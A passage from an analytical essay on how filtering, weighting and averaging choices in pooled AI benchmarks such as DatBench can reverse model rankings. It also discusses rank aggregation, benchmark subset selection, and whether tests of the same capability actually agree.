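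This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, and Li did not adjust the confidence intervals for testing that many. ConvE's lead on the full set was clear in all five training runs, but DistMult's lead on the kept set was clear in only two. The reversal disappeared when Li reweighted the excluded sets so that rare ones counted no more than in WN18RR. The result is good evidence that leaving candidates out can change a close comparison, but only weak evidence that it often does. The rule behind WN18RR also did not use any model's answers, so the result doesn't show how often a filter like DatBench's would cause a reversal.

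The order also depended on the measure. By mean reciprocal rank, which gives a model 1 point for ranking the right answer first, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, DistMult stayed ahead when all candidates were included. The identity doesn't apply to this measure when the filter removes candidates within a query. A model that ranks one kept candidate and one excluded candidate above the right answer scores 1/2 against each group separately but 1/3 against both together, so the combined score is not an average of the separate scores. The same problem arises with scores that require success on a whole group of items, such as a pair of pictures, if a filter removes part of the group.

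Many benchmarks besides WN18RR leave out much of their source data. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks and could calculate the excluded share for seven. It ranged from 20% to 99.97%, though the unit varied from single candidates to whole queries. Li also cites an earlier study of models that predict where cells chemically modify proteins. In seven of eight tasks, an improvement on the benchmark's constructed negative examples reversed on reconstructed ones.

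### Averaging over items, datasets or capabilities

A pooled suite also needs a rule for combining results from datasets of very different sizes. Averaging over items weights each dataset by its size, while averaging over datasets weights them all equally. A third option is to score each capability and then average those scores.

DatBench's general category starts with 214,354 items from VQA-v2, 4,329 from MMBench and 1,730 from MMMU-Pro. VQA-v2 therefore has 97% of the weight in an average over items and a third in an average over datasets. The table shows two invented models whose ranking depends on which average is used.

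| | VQA-v2 | MMBench | MMMU-Pro | Average over items | Average over datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 30 | 79.4 | 60.0 |
| Model B | 78 | 80 | 40 | 77.7 | 66.0 |

*Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* doesn't state how it averages scores within a capability, but the published scores suggest an average over items. Every panel model failed the same 855 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions, so none can have scored above 51% on that dataset in the format used for filtering. If the three datasets counted equally, Qwen3-VL-8B would have needed to average about 93% on the other two to reach its original general score of 78.9%, which is implausibly high given how many flawed questions VQA-v2 contains. The evidence isn't conclusive, because models may have scored higher on MMMU-Pro in its original multiple-choice format.

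When the combined score is an average over items, filtering changes the weights even if nobody intends it to. The exam questions in MMBench and MMMU-Pro made up 2.7% of the general category's weight before filtering. After the blind filter and the judge, their share could be between 0% and about 10%, depending on how many of the removed items came from VQA-v2. The blind filter also changed the balance between capabilities.

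| Capability | Share of items before the blind filter | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| General questions | 47% | 28% |
| Documents | 25% | 33% |
| Counting | 8% | 11% |
| Grounding | 8% | 12% |
| The other five together | 12% | 16% |

DatBench reports nine separate capability scores, which avoids this last problem. Averaging them gives each capability the same weight, so a single bad result can decide a comparison. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 0.2% on grounding and the three other Qwen2.5 models also score below 1%, although all four do well on documents. These models may write coordinates in a form the scoring program doesn't recognise. Averaged over all nine scores, Qwen2.5-VL-7B trails GLM-4.1V-9B-Base by 52.2 to 58.0, but without grounding it leads by 58.7 to 54.6.

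Two other benchmarks show how much the choice of average can change a ranking. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark for models of DNA, ranked 40 models by their average over 100 tasks and by their average over 13 task categories. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. *TasteBench* (2026) asks models to predict the sensory qualities of foods by comparing pairs of products within a category, so a category of 18 products yields 153 pairs and one of 5 yields 10. Weighting the categories equally gave a ranking whose rank correlation with the original was 0.881, although the best model stayed first. Swapping two of the twelve models that were four places apart would have about the same effect. In DatBench's general category, the largest dataset has 124 times as many items as the smallest, so neither result offers much reassurance about DatBench.

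Weighting datasets equally is a common way to stop the largest from dominating. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which pools tests of search systems, publishes both averages but bases its conclusions on the one that weights its source benchmarks equally. It first averages the language versions of each benchmark, so that a benchmark in many languages doesn't count more than once.

Averaging over datasets increases sampling error because it gives small datasets more weight. For a model near 50% on all three general datasets, the standard error is about 0.11 points for an average over the original items and about 0.48 for an average over datasets. *TasteBench* also tries a compromise called partial pooling, which pulls each category's result towards the overall mean, and pulls harder when the category is small and noisy. The pull in that case was about 91%, so the result stayed close to the average over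 pairs.

Equal weights are still a choice about the target population. Splitting one dataset into two doubles its influence, even though the questions are the same. If a builder knows roughly how often each kind of question comes up in use, weighting the datasets by those frequencies is easier to defend than either default.

### A reversal in DatBench's own scores

DatBench has a clear reversal of its own in the general category, between two models from the same line.

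| Model | Original data | DatBench-Full | DatBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 78.6 | 59.8 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.3 | 62.1 | 56.8 |
| Difference (3B minus 7B) | +8.3 | −2.3 | −3.6 |

The smaller model leads by 8.3 points on the original data but trails on both filtered versions. It already trails on DatBench-Full, the version from before Joshi and colleagues selected items by discrimination. DatBench-Full has nearly 60,000 items, so if the score were an average over items, a 2.3-point difference would be much too large to be chance.

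We can use the identity to estimate how the two models scored on the removed items. The blind filter and the judge together removed about 73% of the general items. If the scores are averages over items and the marking didn't change, the 3B model must have scored about 86% on the removed items and the 7B model about 73%. The smaller model would then have led by 12 points on questions that at least some models could answer without looking.

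One possible explanation is that the 3B model relies more on typical answers. It would then do well on pictures of white toilets and lose its advantage once curation removed them. A related possibility is that the 3B model guessed more often when the picture was missing, while the 7B model declined to answer. The blind filter would then have removed more of the questions the 3B model got right, much as a panel model loses points through its own vote.

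The marking may also have changed. If the original scoring required a short exact answer, it may have rejected correct answers that the 7B model gave in full sentences. The 7B model's original score looks low. It is below Qwen3-VL-2B's 72.8, yet on DatBench-Full the 7B model beats Qwen3-VL-8B by 62.1 to 59.8. Converting the multiple-choice questions is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because the two exam datasets contain only 2.7% of the items and so can contribute at most 2.7 points to the smaller model's original lead in an average over items.

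A third kind of explanation is a mismatch in the data or the runs. The paper's table of computing costs lists 246,475 general items, 26,062 more than its tables of filtering results do, so the original score may cover additional questions. An error in running one of the models or recording its results is also possible.

The published totals aren't enough to tell whether the cause is the choice of items or the marking. Someone with the item-level answers could find out by marking both models' VQA-v2 answers with the same program and comparing the results on the kept and removed items. The cause would be the choice of items if the 3B model still led by 12 points on the removed items, and the marking if its lead vanished.

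### Combining rankings instead of scores

Averaging also assumes that a point means the same thing on every dataset. Ghosh and colleagues avoid this assumption in ONEBench, their shared pool of items from many test sets, by turning each result into an order of preference. They treat items as voters and models as candidates. Their method, the Plackett-Luce model, assigns each model a positive strength $\gamma$ such that, in a comparison of two models,

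$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i+\gamma_j}$$

and finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. It can combine right-or-wrong items with graded answers and human preferences. Because models are linked through their results against one another, they don't all need to have answered the same items. The rankings still agreed closely with those from average scores when up to 95% of the results were missing.

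Ghosh and colleagues argue that rankings are more stable than scores. Random wrong labels, for example, lower every model's accuracy but tend not to change the models' order. The argument is a good one for noise that affects all models equally, but it doesn't apply when a filter removes items on which one model did better, as may have happened with the two Qwen models. Joshi and colleagues similarly object that a ranking built from blind-solvable or noisy items inherits their defects.

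The method also doesn't determine how much weight each dataset should get. It counts every item equally, so a dataset with 200,000 items still has 100 times the weight of one with 2,000 unless the user first draws a balanced selection.

*Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark for models that learn an image task from examples, gives datasets equal weight within each task, then ranks the models on each task and averages the ranks. This prevents a measure with a wide numerical range from dominating, but the order of two models can then depend on which other models are in the table. Suppose that A beats B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. A is ahead, with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. If two weaker models are added that come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, A's average rank becomes 2.0 and B's stays at 1.67. B is now ahead,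 although neither model's answers have changed.

This can happen only because the tasks rank the two models differently. If A had won on all three, adding another model could not have put B ahead. Zhang and Hardt (2024) describe a general trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the tasks in a suite differ in how they rank the models, the more a trivial change can alter the combined ranking. A builder can make the combined ranking more stable by dropping tasks whose rankings differ from the rest, but those may be the ones that cover a separate ability.

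### A few benchmarks that stand for many

Another way to decide what a combined score should represent is to list the benchmarks of interest and pick a few that predict the rest. Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, compares several ways of picking them. The recommended method, facility location, gives each benchmark $j$ on the list credit for its correlation with the best stand-in among the chosen set $A$:

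$$F(A) = \sum_j \max_{i \in A}\, \max(r_{ij}, 0)$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between models' scores on benchmarks $i$ and $j$. Each benchmark adds less to $F$ as the selected set grows, a property called submodularity. This guarantees that adding the best remaining benchmark at every step reaches at least 63% of the highest possible value of $F$.

The goal is to choose benchmarks that together predict the rest, which is nearly the opposite of choosing the items that agree best with a total score. Once the set contains one chemistry test, a near-copy of it adds almost nothing. Methods that look for the most informative or unusual benchmark did worse in Smola's tests, because a benchmark that resembles no other predicts the rest poorly.

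Five of MMLU's 57 subjects, chosen this way, explained 92% of the variance in models' scores on the others. Five random subjects explained 89%, so choosing carefully gained little. On BenchPress, a sparse table of published results for 83 models on 49 benchmarks, no method did significantly better than random choice, because too few models had been tested on the same benchmarks.

A plain average of the five chosen subjects would misrepresent the full exam. Three of them are mathematics subjects, so mathematics would get 60% of the weight. The other two, professional psychology and a miscellaneous subject, are the best stand-ins for 48 of the remaining 52 subjects but would together get only 40%. A builder who shortens a suite this way should report the predicted scores on the full list, as Smola does, instead of averaging the five.

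Those predictions cover only the benchmarks on the list. When Smola left out a group of benchmarks while making the selection, the chosen benchmarks predicted that group no better than randomly chosen ones did.

### Whether tests of the same ability agree

A capability label is a meaningful summary only if the tests under it have something in common. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* checks this with results from 53 models. It groups 56 benchmarks under 11 concepts, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias and refusal, then drops eight because of saturated scores or formatting problems. It looks for *convergent validity* (benchmarks with the same label agree) and *discriminant validity* (benchmarks with different labels agree less).

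Capability benchmarks passed the first check but mostly failed the second. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as they did with one another, and only summarisation was distinct from the other capabilities. Many safety benchmarks failed the first check. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between tests with the same label were often close to zero or negative.

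The scoring method also explained more of the agreement between benchmarks than the label did. In a regression on three groups of benchmarks (reasoning, comprehension and refusal), the coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. When the researchers distinguished only between benchmarks marked by a language model and all others, the effect of sharing a concept disappeared. DatBench mixes free-form answers marked by a language model with multiple-choice questions that the tested model must get right in every rotation, so two of its capability scores may also move together partly because they use the same format.

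Some benchmarks seem to be labelled as tests of the wrong thing. BBQ is a test of social bias in which the correct answer is often that the text doesn't give enough information. A model that fails such a question may be biased, or it may just have reasoned badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

A test can be good even when agreement among its items is low. The researchers mention the Apgar score for newborn babies, which combines five signs of health that need not correlate with each other. A safety suite could reasonably combine unrelated risks too, but its builder would have to justify the weights by how much each risk matters, and shouldn't delete items for disagreeing with the total. High agreement doesn't establish that a label is good, because stronger models tend to do better on everything, and the study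 did not remove this general effect.

The same caution applies to DatBench's nine scores. Joshi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between charts and general questions, so those two scores give largely the same information about this panel of models. They also report a correlation of −0.29 between grounding and documents, which they interpret as a sign that some kinds of ability conflict. With 26 models, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. The four Qwen2.5 models have high document scores and get almost no credit for grounding, which would be enough on its own to push the correlation below zero.

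### Why old and new scores need separate trend lines

Filtering changes the items, their weights and sometimes how answers are marked, so scores from before and after curation measure different things. Plotting them on one line can make progress look like decline, or the reverse.

Qwen3-VL-4B scores higher than the older Qwen2.5-VL-3B on both datasets, by 0.2 points on the original data and 6.7 points on DatBench. But if a chart of general ability showed Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on the original data, 78.6%, followed by Qwen3-VL-4B's score on DatBench, 59.9%, the newer model would appear to be 19 points worse.

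The error can go the other way on counting. Qwen3-VL-2B scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL-7B on both versions, by 4.2 points on the original items and 2.1 on DatBench. But comparing its 90.3% on DatBench with Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 80.4% on the original items makes it look about 10 points better.

No fixed correction can convert scores from before filtering into scores from after it, because filtering lowers models' scores by different amounts. Between the original general questions and DatBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score falls by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's by 25.4 and InternVL2-2B's by 50.8. A formula fitted to several models might convert typical scores, but it would fail for pairs like the two Qwen2.5-VL models, whose order reverses.

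The best solution is to run the older models on the new suite and start a new trend line with their scores. If an older model is no longer available, evaluators can score its stored answers to the kept items, as long as the questions and marking haven't changed. Running several models on both versions for a while also shows how much of a jump in scores comes from the change of test.

The same applies to any repeat of DatBench's selection for newer models. Each revision would need a version number and its own line. Items common to all versions could have one continuous line, though they would gradually become so easy that they no longer distinguished the newest models.
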